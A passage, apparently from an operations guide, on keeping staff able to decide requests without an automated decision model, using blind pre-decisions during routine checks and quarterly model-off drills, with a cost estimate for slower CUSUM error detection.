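- **New staff.** People who joined after the model arrived may never have settled an easy case, so they should learn to do so before they see its decisions.
- **Pressure.** At least once a quarter, a whole shift works through a drill with the model off and a growing queue.

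Staff can get most of their practice at deciding requests accurately from checks the shop already makes. They normally read the model's decision and judge whether it is right. If they decided each request before seeing the model's answer and then compared the two, the check would measure their accuracy as well as the model's, and the model's answer couldn't influence theirs.

Deciding a request takes five minutes, while checking one usually takes four. Staff have 180 spare minutes an hour after spending 20 on the fallback's decisions, enough for 36 of these checks at five minutes each instead of the usual 50 at four. The CUSUM alarm at level 5 would then take about 30 minutes to detect a 15% error rate, up from 22, adding about $250 to the cost of each fault. If such a fault starts once every 1,000 hours, the practice costs the shop about 25 cents an hour.
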